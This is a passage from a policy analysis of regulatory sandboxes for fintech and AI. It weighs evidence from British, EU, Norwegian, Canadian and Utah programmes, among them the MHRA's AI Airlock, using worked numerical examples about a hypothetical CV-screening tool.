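The two studies also use different methods. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entering a sandbox vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive, so their main estimate of capital raised may describe one kind of firm better than it describes the average firm. Hellmann and colleagues think this may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Both studies cover so few firms that their results are uncertain.

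Hellmann and colleagues did find a benefit for firms outside the sandbox. Two or three quarters after a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after four quarters more of them raised money. This may be because competitors learn what the regulator will accept. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in Britain agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment.

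This evidence has weaknesses, though the researchers call it strong. They compared two outcomes in nine quarters each, and chance alone would make about two of those 18 comparisons significant at the weakest level they report. The FCA may also have chosen firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Allen cites a study by Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo that found sandboxes had favourable effects on fintech firms' venture funding. But a government is more likely to open a sandbox when its fintech industry is already growing. According to Ahern, policymakers surveyed by the World Bank had mixed views on whether sandboxes had increased competition.

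### Time to market

Neither British study recorded how long firms took to launch their products. Firms told the FCA that authorisation was much simpler and faster when they considered regulation from the start and had a case officer to help. The firms are well placed to judge whether the help was useful, but they can't know how long authorisation would have taken without it.

A sandbox also takes time. Suppose the CV firm spends three months applying and planning, then six months on the test. If legal doubts would otherwise have delayed the release by a year, the sandbox saves three months. If a lawyer could have settled those doubts in four months, the sandbox adds five. Some of those five months may still be worthwhile, because the firm would have needed to test the tool anyway.

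The FCA's sandbox had an advantage that most AI sandboxes lack, because it helped firms prepare for the FCA authorisation that many of them need before they can trade. The AI Act generally requires a conformity assessment for a high-risk system, rather than a licence from a public authority. Developers can rely on harmonised standards for this assessment, as Ahern explains. These standards are technical specifications written to match the Act's requirements.

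A system that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. A sandbox test doesn't create that presumption, so Ahern thinks firms may choose to follow the standards instead. They may also worry about sharing confidential information with an authority. A sandbox should therefore save the most time where the standards are missing or too vague for the product.

### Evidence from AI sandboxes

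All the findings above on investment and survival come from financial firms that entered a sandbox before the generative AI boom. Some of these firms used AI, but the researchers did not measure them separately. The findings may not apply to AI companies, many of which have had much less trouble attracting investors. A small firm with a CV-screening tool is probably more like the fintech start-ups than like a well-known AI laboratory.

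The FCA now runs AI Live Testing, which supports firms that want to use AI in live markets, and the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms computing power for earlier experiments. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on both for examples of good and poor practice. Such examples can save other firms time, as can the guidelines from Spain's AI sandbox. To learn whether the tests themselves saved time, an authority would have to compare participants' launch dates with those of similar firms that did not take part.

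Comparing participants with other firms is difficult when a sandbox is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a survival difference as large as Britain's (75% of participants against 60% of other firms), researchers would need about 150 firms in each group. Spain's sandbox opened with 12 systems. Authorities could pool their data across countries if they recorded the same things, such as when each firm applied, started testing and released its product.

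### What a sandbox costs to run

The benefits have to be weighed against the work regulators put in. The best source on this is *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a UN-backed report by the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF that Allen cites in her review of fintech sandboxes. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources they would need.

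One developing country had already spent 18 months designing its sandbox. Internal consultation alone took about 115 to 145 working days of staff time, mostly from senior managers. Even in rich countries, regulators usually needed at least six months. One regulator then had the equivalent of ten full-time staff working on its sandbox. Another had only one person, which limited what its sandbox could do.

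An AI sandbox could easily cost more. To supervise the CV tool's test, an authority needs people who understand machine learning, employment discrimination and data protection. It can borrow some of them from other agencies, but then someone has to coordinate the agencies.

### The cross-border financial trial

Coordination was a large part of the problem when financial regulators tried to run tests in several countries at once. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of regulators, began with a pilot in 2019. JD Supra reported that eight firms got as far as planning a test, but none produced a plan that satisfied every country involved.

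GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) describes a second attempt with 23 regulators. They received 38 applications and accepted nine firms for detailed planning, two of which reached live testing. Applications opened in October 2020 and the tests began in July 2021, so a firm that applied on the first day waited about nine months.

Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every regulator it wanted to work with, and some firms named more than a dozen. If a firm has a 70% chance of satisfying each regulator, and the decisions are independent, it has a 34% chance of satisfying three and about a 1% chance of satisfying twelve. Some regulators also required a firm to hold a licence or have a licensed partner in their country. Other applicants had ideas that weren't ready for testing. The lead regulators had to manage all the applications and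 answer questions from both sides.

The two successful firms had products that regulators could use themselves. Bedrock AI's tool searched company documents for signs of a coming crisis, and the other firm designed a template for sustainability reports. According to GFIN, Bedrock's tool did in seconds what would take an expert several hours. Both tests seem to have been useful, but neither showed that a firm could bring a new product to consumers in several countries sooner. Allen notes that GFIN has not run tests with another group since.

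Cross-border AI sandboxes should be easier to run in the EU because the AI Act already applies in every member state. Authorities could still disagree about what the Act requires of a particular system.

### Advice instead of a test

Most legal questions can be settled without a live test, according to the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF. They cite Singapore's financial regulator, which gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox. Forty applied, and about 30 of those later withdrew or went ahead without the sandbox. About ten, or 7% of the 140, still needed the sandbox.

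That evidence is suggestive, but it comes from an interview with one regulator. It also groups firms that no longer needed a test with firms that withdrew, some of which may have given up without getting an answer.

The same report allows a rough comparison between sandboxes and innovation offices:

| | Regulatory sandbox | Innovation office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to set up | At least six months, often longer | Often short, with no new law needed |
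| Staff | One, three and ten full-time staff in three examples | Two or three at the start |
| Reach by about 2019 | Around 100 firms worldwide | Around 600 each in Britain and the Netherlands |
| Live testing | Yes | No |

The worldwide figure for sandboxes looks low, since the FCA alone had accepted 118 firms by April 2019, but innovation offices reached so many more firms that this hardly affects the comparison. A bigger problem is that a firm counted by an innovation office may have had one phone call, while a sandbox participant had months of help.

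Suppose the same budget could pay for a sandbox with 20 participants a year or an office that advises 300 firms. If the sandbox saves each participant six months, it saves 120 months in total. The office would save as much by saving each firm 12 days. An authority that mainly wants to speed up development should therefore usually start with an office.

An office is less useful when a firm's question is not about the law. Its staff can tell the CV firm whether its tool counts as high-risk, but not how often recruiters will defer to the rankings. Advice also can't remove a rule that forbids a product, as Doctronic's case shows. Some start-ups complained that their regulator didn't understand the technology well enough to give useful advice, and this problem would be at least as serious with AI.

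An authority can offer both advice and a sandbox, and send a firm to the sandbox only when advice isn't enough. Canadian regulators required firms to discuss their plans before applying. Singapore introduced ready-made test conditions so that firms with low-risk products wouldn't have to negotiate their own.

### Small firms and large ones

Investment increased most for small, young firms in the study by Cornelli and colleagues. Entering the sandbox increased the capital raised by about 11% for firms under four years old and by about 3% for older ones. These percentages have the same problem with units as the overall figure. Firms that belonged to large companies raised no more money after entry. They may have joined for other reasons, such as to learn what the FCA expected of a new product.

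The EU gives small firms free, priority access to sandboxes, but they still have to spend staff time on testing. If the test takes up half of one employee's time, a firm with five employees uses 10% of its working hours, while a company with a thousand employees uses 0.05%.

Giving small firms priority helps them only when suitable applicants outnumber places. The AI Act requires authorities to allow "broad and equal access" and keep up with demand, as Ahern points out, but an understaffed authority can't do both while favouring small firms. An authority that favours them may also learn about fewer of the systems that affect the most people. A recruitment platform with thousands of customers could do more harm than the CV firm, so an authority concerned mainly with safety might want to test the platform first, while one concerned mainly with competition would choose the CV firm.

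Large companies can afford lawyers and their own testing, so it is reasonable to give small firms priority when places are scarce and the aim is to speed up development. An authority could reserve most places for small firms and keep a few for systems with an unusually wide reach.

### Firms that don't get in

A firm that the authority rejects may be worse off than if there were no sandbox, because its competitor gets free advice and a public sign of the regulator's interest. Allen describes this as regulators "picking winners" and notes that they often have few established criteria for choosing. Suppose two firms sell equally good CV tools and the authority has room for one. If an investor takes the choice as a judgment on quality, the other firm loses money for a reason unrelated to its product.

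Defenders of sandboxes can cite the possible benefit to outsiders that Hellmann and colleagues found. An authority can increase that benefit by publishing the legal guidance it gave participants, with trade secrets removed. A rejected firm would then get the same guidance somewhat later, but not the same publicity.

When more applicants meet its standards than the sandbox can take, the authority could choose among them by lottery. Investors would then have less reason to think the chosen firms were better than the others. Researchers could also measure how much the sandbox itself helped by comparing the chosen firms with those that missed out, because the two groups would differ only by chance. This would largely solve the selection problem in the British studies, though with a dozen firms a year, a clear result would require many years or several countries.

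### Authorities that compete for firms

Authorities also compete with one another. About a quarter of regulators seem to have launched sandboxes without first studying whether they were feasible or whether firms wanted them, according to the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF. Some apparently wanted only to keep up with other countries. Hellmann and colleagues count 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021, so opening one no longer makes a country stand out much.

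Competition can lead authorities to answer questions faster and hire better staff, but it can also make them more lenient. Ahern warns that firms may choose among the EU's AI sandboxes according to how each authority interprets the AI Act, whose broad principles leave room for disagreement. One country's authority might let the CV firm continue its test with a ten-point gap between the rejection rates of men and women, while another's would stop it at five points. The firm would then have a reason to apply to the first, and after release it could sell the tool in both countries.

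Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to issue common guidance so that firms get consistent answers. Authorities could still compete on how quickly they answer applications and how well they understand the products.

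## What regulators learn and whether rules improve

Common guidance will help firms only if the authorities have learned something worth passing on. The case for sandboxes depends on the authorities learning such lessons and on the rules improving as a result.

Suppose the authority supervising the CV tool notices that recruiters stop reading low-ranked CVs after about ten weeks. This will improve a rule only if somebody records it in useful detail, publishes it so that others can check it, and persuades the rule-makers to act. If noticing, recording, publishing and persuading each succeed 70% of the time, only 24% of such problems lead to a better rule.

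The UK's AI Airlock has published enough to follow this chain most of the way.

### Applicants and questions in the AI Airlock

The MHRA regulates medical software under rules from 2002, which were written for products that stay much the same after approval. It set up the Airlock to find out where those rules are unclear or out of date for AI.

The AI Airlock pilot ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the agency received 40 applications and admitted five developers, four of whom finished, but Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) counts 36 applications. The four products raised largely separate problems, such as how to limit false statements by language models and how to explain a model's output to a clinician.

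For the second phase, from April 2025, the MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products. This time it grouped them around three questions:

- When does a product go beyond its intended purpose, and when does that make it a medical device or put it in a higher risk class?
- How should firms monitor a product after release, and which updates could they get approved in advance?
- How should firms measure the performance of AI that analyses patient samples?

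At least two products addressed each question, so the agency could see whether a problem was peculiar to one of them.

### Who ran the tests

The firms did most of the testing themselves. They agreed test plans with the MHRA, tested for about five months and wrote their own case studies. Agency staff led a separate review, which compared the products with existing law and guidance to find gaps. The MHRA warns that the case studies are not its guidance or policy.

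Only three of the seven firms ran such tests. The other four took part in workshops in February 2026, where regulators, clinicians, patient representatives and companies discussed invented scenarios. An innovation office could have held the same workshops, but workshops could not have replaced the live test of the AI note-taker TORTUS, which gave different results from the simulation.

### The evaluation by Woodnewton

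The MHRA appointed a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the second phase of the Airlock. Woodnewton interviewed people involved, watched some of the sessions, surveyed a wider group and read the programme's documents. It found that people were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran the Airlock and valued having regulators and firms in the same room. Some thought that the workshops were too theoretical, or that those who knew the regulations best did most of the talking. Technical experts wanted six to twelve months for testing.

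The most consistent complaint, according to the MHRA, was that the programme needed to produce clearer guidance and policy changes. One participant said the real value would come "when the learnings from Airlock are translated into guidance and regulation."

Woodnewton's methods are good for finding out what people thought of the programme, but they can't show whether the MHRA learned anything it would otherwise have missed. An evaluator could check this by asking staff before each test what result they expect, then comparing their answers with what happened. The participants also had reasons to be grateful, since the agency had chosen them and given them months of attention, so their complaint is more informative than their praise.

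### From recommendations to rules

The second phase led to 31 recommendations. The MHRA addressed 13 to itself, ten to manufacturers, seven to the organisations that certify medical devices, and one to everybody. Only one of the 13 is explicitly for new law, which would let firms get planned updates approved in advance. Most of the others are for new or better guidance.

Some of these changes also depend on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise on a new regulatory framework. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026), and the government accepted all of them on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026).

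| Airlock recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Clearer guidance on when AI software is a medical device | Published for one kind of product, AI note-takers |
| A legal basis for approving updates in advance | The National Commission proposed a similar mechanism, and the government accepted it |
| Better reporting of incidents | The National Commission proposed this too, and the government accepted it |
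| Practical guidance on AI devices in general | The MHRA was still working towards it |

The note-taking guidance comes closest to a rule change. MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) addresses when a note-taker starts to influence clinical decisions, which is the question TORTUS took to the Airlock. A tool that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device, but it becomes one if it also suggests diagnoses, even if an on-screen warning tells clinicians not to rely on it. The Airlock had likewise found that disclaimers don't keep a product within its intended purpose.

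The agency doesn't mention the Airlock when it explains why it wrote the guidance, so the Airlock's influence is likely but unproven. The guidance also makes little use of the Airlock's most worrying result, the drift in a fifth of TORTUS's live notes even with both safeguards on. The agency expects manufacturers to design against such errors, but its guidance says that unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose. A note-taker with the same error rate could therefore remain outside medical device law. That may be reasonable, because clinicians have to check the notes, but the guidance doesn't take the Airlock's figures into account.

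### What the National Commission took from the Airlock

The MHRA wrote in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that it was already passing findings from the Airlock pilot to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) describes the programme as a direct contribution to the evidence. The Commission's research report includes a chapter on the Airlock.

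The recommendations overlap a good deal. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the National Commission recommends more sandboxes, letting firms get planned changes authorised in advance, more regular performance reports, and a better Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians report problems.

But it could have reached these conclusions without the Airlock. In its own research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done about monitoring after release. The MHRA had already published principles for approving updates in advance. The Airlock probably contributed mainly worked examples of existing ideas. These are still useful because officials drafting guidance on updates need to know what a real update looks like.

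Accepting a recommendation also doesn't change a rule. In late November 2026, the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page still listed improved guidance as a goal of the programme. The government is funding a third phase at £1.2 million a year until 2029, and one of that phase's stated aims is to turn findings into guidance.

### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

In Utah, similar work led to a statute within a year. The 2024 law that created the state's AI office also set up a learning laboratory, where the office studies one use of AI at a time and advises the legislature. The office started with mental health and consulted clinicians, researchers and companies.

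The legislature drew on this work in H.B. 452, which the governor signed in March 2025. The law requires a mental health chatbot to tell users that it is an AI. It also restricts advertising in conversations and generally bars suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information. A supplier that keeps and follows a written safety policy has a defence against some legal claims.

The law is better evidence that the consultation was useful than that live tests were. The office signed its first agreement on legal relief only in late 2024, with a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers, so legislators could not have seen a full year of results before they voted.

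*Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the state's approach as "learn-as-it-goes", with companies testing their products while officials study which rules might be necessary. The prescription pilots will show more clearly whether this works, because if Utah changes its licensing law after them, the change can be checked against what doctors found when they reviewed the renewals.

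### What volunteers can't teach

Joining a sandbox is voluntary. Allen points out that regulators therefore learn nothing from firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or from firms that insist the law doesn't apply to them. Regulators then choose among the volunteers, which can skew the sample further.

Suppose 100 firms each sell a CV-ranking tool, and half are careful. If 10% of the careful firms' tools and 40% of the careless firms' tools are seriously biased, 25% of all tools are biased. If 20 careful firms and five careless ones apply to the sandbox, only 16% of the applicants' tools are biased. An authority that judged the market by these applicants would underestimate the share of biased tools by more than a third.

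In the Airlock's second phase, 76% of applications came from small or very small companies, and 68% concerned prototypes or products that had not reached clinical use. Only 14% concerned products already on the market, so the applications were a poor sample for learning how products change after release, which was part of one of the three questions. The third phase focuses on such changes, and the MHRA has opened it to academics and other developers as well as device manufacturers.

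How much the skew matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. One product is enough to show that a rule is ambiguous, even if it isn't typical, and most of the Airlock's recommendations to the MHRA concern ambiguous rules. But seven volunteers can't show how common a fault is, or how strict a rule should be for everyone else.

### How a regulator comes to share a firm's view

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. It can involve bribes or promises of jobs, but Allen is more concerned about a subtler form. A regulator that gets most of its information from an industry may come to share the industry's outlook, especially if it lacks the technical staff to question what it hears. She thinks sandboxes make this worse, because a regulator that has chosen a firm for its sandbox wants that firm to succeed.

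It could happen to the authority supervising the CV tool as follows:

1. The authority chooses the CV firm from 20 applicants, and a minister praises the choice.
2. Staff talk to the firm's engineers every week. They never meet a rejected applicant.
3. In the fourth month, the gap between the rejection rates of older and younger applicants reaches 11 percentage points, one point above the limit.
4. The firm explains that older people happened to apply for the more competitive jobs. Nobody at the authority can check this without the firm's help, and stopping the test would embarrass the people who chose the firm. The authority raises the limit to 12 points.
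5. The firm drafts a final report that describes the old limit as unworkable.
6. The authority issues guidance that recommends a 12-point limit for every firm.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and the firm's explanation may be true, but the authority never tested it. An independent statistician could have done so by comparing older and younger applicants for the same jobs. Because the authority learned from the sandbox, its mistake now affects applicants to employers that never took part in the test.

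Evidence about real regulators is harder to interpret. Allen cites Doug Sarro's study of Canadian securities regulators, who ran sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that they tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional markets or had harmed consumers seriously enough to draw attention to their inaction. He thinks this lends some weight to the concern that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. But regulators who didn't understand the new risks would have behaved in much the same way.

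The Airlock offers a small test of industry influence, because TORTUS, a participant, had a commercial interest in how strictly the MHRA regulates note-takers. The company had earlier placed its own product in the lowest risk class. In June 2026 it obtained certification in a higher class, which requires an outside assessment, and it says its product was the first note-taker certified at that level. In TORTUS's *How to buy AVT* (2026), the company's chief executive declares his interest and advises health service buyers to choose products certified in that class. Requiring certification for all note-takers would have put his competitors at a disadvantage. The MHRA's guidance leaves simple note-takers outside device law, so TORTUS did not get the rule that would have helped it most. The lighter rule may suit other companies, however, and a single case can't show that the agency resists pressure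 from the industry as a whole.

### Trade secrets and public lessons

A firm will tell an authority more if it trusts the authority to keep its secrets, but the more the authority keeps secret, the less anyone else learns. Allen adds that regulators may be reluctant to share information even with one another, because each wants the firms in its own sandbox to do well. She compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators failed to discuss risks that cut across their areas.

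Published reports can also leave out the information outsiders most need. The ICO's report on Onfido, for instance, gave no error rates. The summary of the Airlock's pilot report names the four developers that finished but not the fifth, whose reasons for leaving may be as instructive as the others' results.

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, an authority may publish a participant's exit report only if the firm agrees. The CV firm could therefore veto a report that made its tool look bad. An authority could reduce this problem by deciding before the test which figures it will publish regardless of the result, such as the number of applicants, the rejection rates by sex and age, and any hard stops. None of these would reveal how the tool works. Some firms might refuse to join on those terms, probably including some with the most to hide.

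### Outside experts and public reports

Defenders of sandboxes reply that outsiders can act as a check on a regulator. The Airlock has a committee of experts from other regulators, the health service, certification bodies and universities. Some of them pointed out that nobody verifies the manufacturer's statement of a device's purpose when it goes on the market in the lowest risk class. They suggested publishing these statements, and the MHRA included this in its recommendations to itself. This is some evidence that outsiders can raise problems that participants have little reason to mention.

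The committee can only advise, though. After the pilot, the MHRA dropped the name "Supervisory Committee" to make this clearer. The board above it includes industry representatives alongside clinicians, academics and officials. Woodnewton recommended a larger expert committee with more patient involvement.

The National Commission also included representatives of Google and Microsoft, according to HTN's *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges* (2025). The commission still recommended fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and closer oversight of some products that firms now register without an outside check. Both proposals would cost the industry money, though the industry representatives may have made them milder.

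The MHRA also published TORTUS's disappointing live results alongside its better simulation results, so buyers and competitors can compare them. A regulator interested only in promoting its participants might have left out the live results.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each national authority to report on its sandbox every year, starting one year after the sandbox opens. The report must cover incidents, lessons learned and, where relevant, possible changes to the Act. The authority must publish the report or a summary, and the European Commission must take it into account where appropriate.

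This reporting duty makes it harder for an authority to withhold what it learns, but the authority still reports on its own sandbox, and a summary can omit awkward details. A sandbox that opens on the deadline of 2 August 2027 won't have a report due until August 2028. Even then, the European Commission can only propose changes to the Act, which Parliament and the Council would have to adopt.

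## What happens after a system leaves the sandbox

Sandboxes make releases safer only if someone acts on a bad result. The firm can fix or drop its product, or a public authority can stop its sale. Otherwise, a harmful product can still go on sale, even if the authority learned a great deal from the test.

### Signs of responsible deployment

A firm deploys a system responsibly if it releases the system only after the known risks meet a stated standard, monitors it afterwards, and withdraws it if it stops meeting that standard. An outsider could check each of these conditions for the CV-ranking tool.

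| Stage | What an outsider could check | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a bad result | Whether the firm changed the tool, narrowed its use or gave it up, and whether it repeated the failed test | A firm may give up because it ran out of money |
| Release | Whether the version on sale is the one that passed, and whether the compliance documents mention the faults found in the test | The documents can be complete while the tool is unfair |
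| Monitoring | How often the firm still compares rejection rates by sex and age | A firm can collect figures that nobody reads |
| Incidents | Confirmed data leaks and unfair rejections per 100,000 applicants | A careful firm finds more of its own mistakes |
| Withdrawal | Days between the tool exceeding its limit and the firm switching it off | A tool that never exceeds its limit provides no evidence |

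The most useful single figure is the share of systems with a bad result that reach the market unchanged. Suppose 20 firms take part and six of their tools fail a test for bias. Four firms fix the fault, one abandons its tool and one releases its tool unchanged. An authority that reported only that 19 of the 20 tools reached the market would count the unfixed tool as a success.

An authority should also worry if no participant ever changes or drops a product, because that probably means it is admitting only safe products, running weak tests or letting firms ignore the results. In the earlier numerical example, the test would catch a harmful tool from about 18 of every 100 participants, so some of them should be redesigning or abandoning their tools.

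### The EU's exit report

Article 57 of the AI Act requires the authority to write an exit report on each project's activities, results and lessons. A firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It may use both documents to speed up its conformity assessment.

Completing sandbox testing does not mean a system has been approved. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* that the authority interprets the law for the firm but does not carry out a formal conformity assessment. They expect the exit report to serve as supporting evidence in later audits.

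A bad exit report has less effect than a good one, because the Act requires officials to count the report in a firm's favour but does not bar release after a bad one. The maker of a recruitment tool also carries out its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the firm has to read the report before the tool goes on sale.

The authority's power to suspend a test has a similar limit. To keep a discriminatory CV tool off the market, officials have to use their ordinary enforcement powers, which include ordering a firm to withdraw a product. The firm would take a considerable risk by releasing the tool anyway, because a court or regulator could later see that it had ignored a written warning.

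Customers may also read more into the report than it contains. *Developing Regulatory Sandboxes* (Jokinen, Lagstedt and colleagues, 2026) counts a report on a completed trial as a benefit for small firms because it can reassure investors, partners and customers. But two firms selling CV-screening tools could both advertise that they had completed the sandbox, even if the rejection rates for men and women differed by two percentage points with one tool and nine with the other. An authority could prevent this by putting the main results on the first page and requiring any firm that mentions the sandbox in its advertising to publish that page.

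Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, every provider has to monitor its system after release and report serious incidents, whether or not it took part in a sandbox. Buscemi and colleagues' plan for running a sandbox includes a monitoring phase after exit, which would be the natural time to compare the incidents with the exit report and find out what the test missed.

### Utah's expiring relief

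Utah ties the test more closely to what follows, because its legal relief expires. When an agreement like Doctronic's ends, so does the state's promise not to enforce the licensing rule. Unless the state extends the agreement or changes the law, the company then has to put a licensed practitioner back in charge of each prescription renewal or stop offering renewals, and the state doesn't have to prove that the system caused harm.

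The company's last reports are important because they provide much of the evidence the state uses to decide on an extension. They would be more useful if the agreement listed the questions a final report had to answer. For Doctronic, these might include how many renewals a doctor would have refused, how many patients were harmed, and what the company changed after each mistake.

A pilot's end date becomes harder to enforce as the service grows. Ending a pilot with 250 patients causes little disruption, but ending one with 50,000 could leave many people without their medicine. Before a pilot expands, the state could make it easier to end by requiring a plan for handing patients over to doctors or pharmacists.

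### Canadian crypto platforms that never quite left

In Canada's sandboxes for crypto trading platforms, securities regulators waived or modified rules for individual firms because existing law broadly prohibited what the platforms did. These special terms would presumably end when a firm left the sandbox.

*Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) reports that regulators kept supervising platforms through individual waivers long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. In early 2025, 19 platforms were operating under these waivers. The terms sometimes differed between platforms, and the regulators had not publicly explained why.

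The written terms were not always a reliable guide to what regulators would allow, either. During 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins (cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value), although their public statements suggested that the waivers did not allow it.

Sarro does credit the regulators with reducing the most serious risk to customers, that a platform's managers would steal their assets or fail to keep them safe. The collapses of QuadrigaCX in 2019 and FTX in 2022 had made that risk obvious. The regulators were slower to act on less familiar risks.

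This evidence gives mixed support to the premise that someone acts on the result. Customers were probably safer with continued supervision than if the platforms had left the sandbox without any. But the regulators had no deadline for deciding whether the trial had worked. Allen adds that weaknesses in a trial's protections can persist after the public launch if the trial's terms stay in place.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose an authority suspends the rule that a recruiter must sign each rejection letter, first for six months and then, through renewals, for three years. By then hundreds of employers use the CV tool, and the authority can't restore the rule without disrupting them. The firm's competitors still have to collect signatures. Sarro asks when regulators should have to replace individual waivers with general rules. Legislators could allow one renewal, after which the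 old rule either applies to the participant again or changes for everyone.

### NAV's sick-leave model

In Norway, a sandbox project uncovered a legal problem in a system that was almost ready for use. NAV, the welfare agency mentioned earlier, must meet with an employee on sick leave, their employer and their doctor by the 26th week of leave, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. It has to decide by week 17 whether to hold the meeting. NAV suspected that it was holding too many of these meetings, so it built a machine-learning model to predict how long each absence would last.

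NAV's advisers would still make the decision. An early design showed them a prediction with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one.

NAV joined the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's sandbox in 2021. The exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), cast doubt on whether NAV could lawfully develop the model at all, although NAV had already done thorough legal work and the project had looked likely to be a quality check.

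Training a model requires different data from using it. The authority thought the law could allow NAV to use a prediction when deciding about someone currently on sick leave. To train the model, however, NAV needed records of many people who had been on sick leave in the past, including their diagnoses and free text from their sick notes. The statutes let NAV collect information to decide a particular case, and the authority doubted that they were clear enough to cover training. This doubt also affected use, because NAV could lawfully use the model only if it had developed it lawfully.

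The project also looked at NAV's hope of eventually automating the decision on whether to hold a meeting. People must attend the meetings NAV calls them to, and in extreme cases they can lose sick pay if they don't. Calling a meeting automatically might therefore break the rule against fully automated decisions with serious effects, but an automatic decision not to hold one might be lawful if people had a real chance to ask for a meeting.

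The conclusions from the sandbox project of NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, are neither binding decisions nor prior approval, according to *NAV*, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's English summary of the project. NAV was therefore free to ignore them. The authority advised that any further development would need a clear basis in legislation, which neither it nor NAV could pass.

NAV then raised the problem with the government in *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023), its comments on a new digital strategy. The agency wrote that public bodies could still be unsure how far they may reuse personal data for analysis. It praised the sandbox but complained of a lack of support for following up problems that projects had exposed. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, also found a strong need to clarify legal questions about the state's use of AI.

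It is unclear whether NAV ever used the sick-leave model, paused it or gave it up. Later research suggests that the agency has been generally cautious about AI. *Menneske og maskin* (Andresen and Nygaard, 2026) reports that NAV sorts new jobseekers with a simple tool based on fixed rules, and that the legal framework for more advanced AI support is not necessarily in place. But the study examined how NAV assesses people who need help finding work, so it offers little evidence about what happened to the sick-leave model.

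Sandbox testing revealed a serious problem before NAV put the model into use, as supporters hope it will, but it was much less successful at getting anyone to solve the problem. Almost two years after the exit report, NAV was still asking for help with questions that came up in the sandbox. A public agency also has strong reasons to respect a regulator's legal doubts, whereas a start-up running out of money might release its product and hope that nobody objects.

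### Other follow-up of AI participants

*Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), a review of the same sandbox by the consultancy Agenda Kaupang, covers ten completed projects. The consultants held 25 interviews, including six with participants, who thought they had benefited a great deal.

The interviews include some evidence that people acted on what they learned. One participant discovered that the law did not adequately cover its algorithm and could itself take responsibility for getting the rules changed. After another project, the Data Protection Authority gave its views on a regulation. An outside expert knew of a project that had stopped because of a rule under a different ministry. The consultants recommended that the authority consider how to follow up on the need for new rules during and after projects.

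They also thought participants were unlikely to have gained as much in any other way, but they had no comparison group. They focused on what participants learned and how they experienced the sandbox, rather than on how many of the ten systems went into use or later caused harm.

Individual successes, such as TORTUS's certification in a higher risk class, are easier to find. But companies have more reason to announce a certificate than to disclose that they ignored a warning, so these cases can't show how often participants act on bad results.

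### Testing with and without liability

A firm is more likely to act on a bad result if ignoring it would be expensive. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles make this argument with a mathematical model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the model, a developer chooses how novel an algorithm to build. A more novel algorithm may be worth more, but its effects on other people are harder to predict. The developer considers only its own return unless a rule makes it pay for harm to others. Testing has a cost, but it can reveal that harm before full release.

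Some researchers conclude that neither mandatory testing nor required regulatory approval is enough to produce the best result for society. If testing is cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the CV firm can build one of two tools. The cautious tool summarises CVs, earns 10 and harms nobody. The bold tool scores applicants from recorded interviews and earns 14. It has an 80% chance of doing harm of 3 and a 20% chance of doing harm of 100. The firm's earnings stand for all the benefits to society, and testing is free and always reveals the harm. The regulator forbids release if the harm exceeds the benefit. If the firm is liable, its victims can recover at most 6, because by then it has paid most of its profit to its owners.

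| Rule | Firm's expected gain from the bold tool | Tool the firm builds | Value to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 | Bold | −8.4 |
| Testing and approval | 11.2 | Bold | 8.8 |
| Liability | 10.4 | Bold | −8.4 |
| Testing, approval and liability | 8.8 | Cautious | 10 |

Testing and approval keep the disastrous version off the market, so society does much better than with no rule. But the firm still prefers the bold tool, because in the other 80% of cases it earns 14 and pays nothing for the harm of 3 that the tool causes. Liability alone makes the firm pay for that smaller harm, but it pays only 6 for a disaster that costs society 100.

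The combination works because testing removes the disasters the firm couldn't pay for, and liability makes it pay for the harm that remains. The bold tool is then worth 0.8 × (14 − 3) = 8.8 to the firm, less than the cautious tool. In this example, the test only has to catch more than a quarter of the disasters for the firm to choose the cautious tool.

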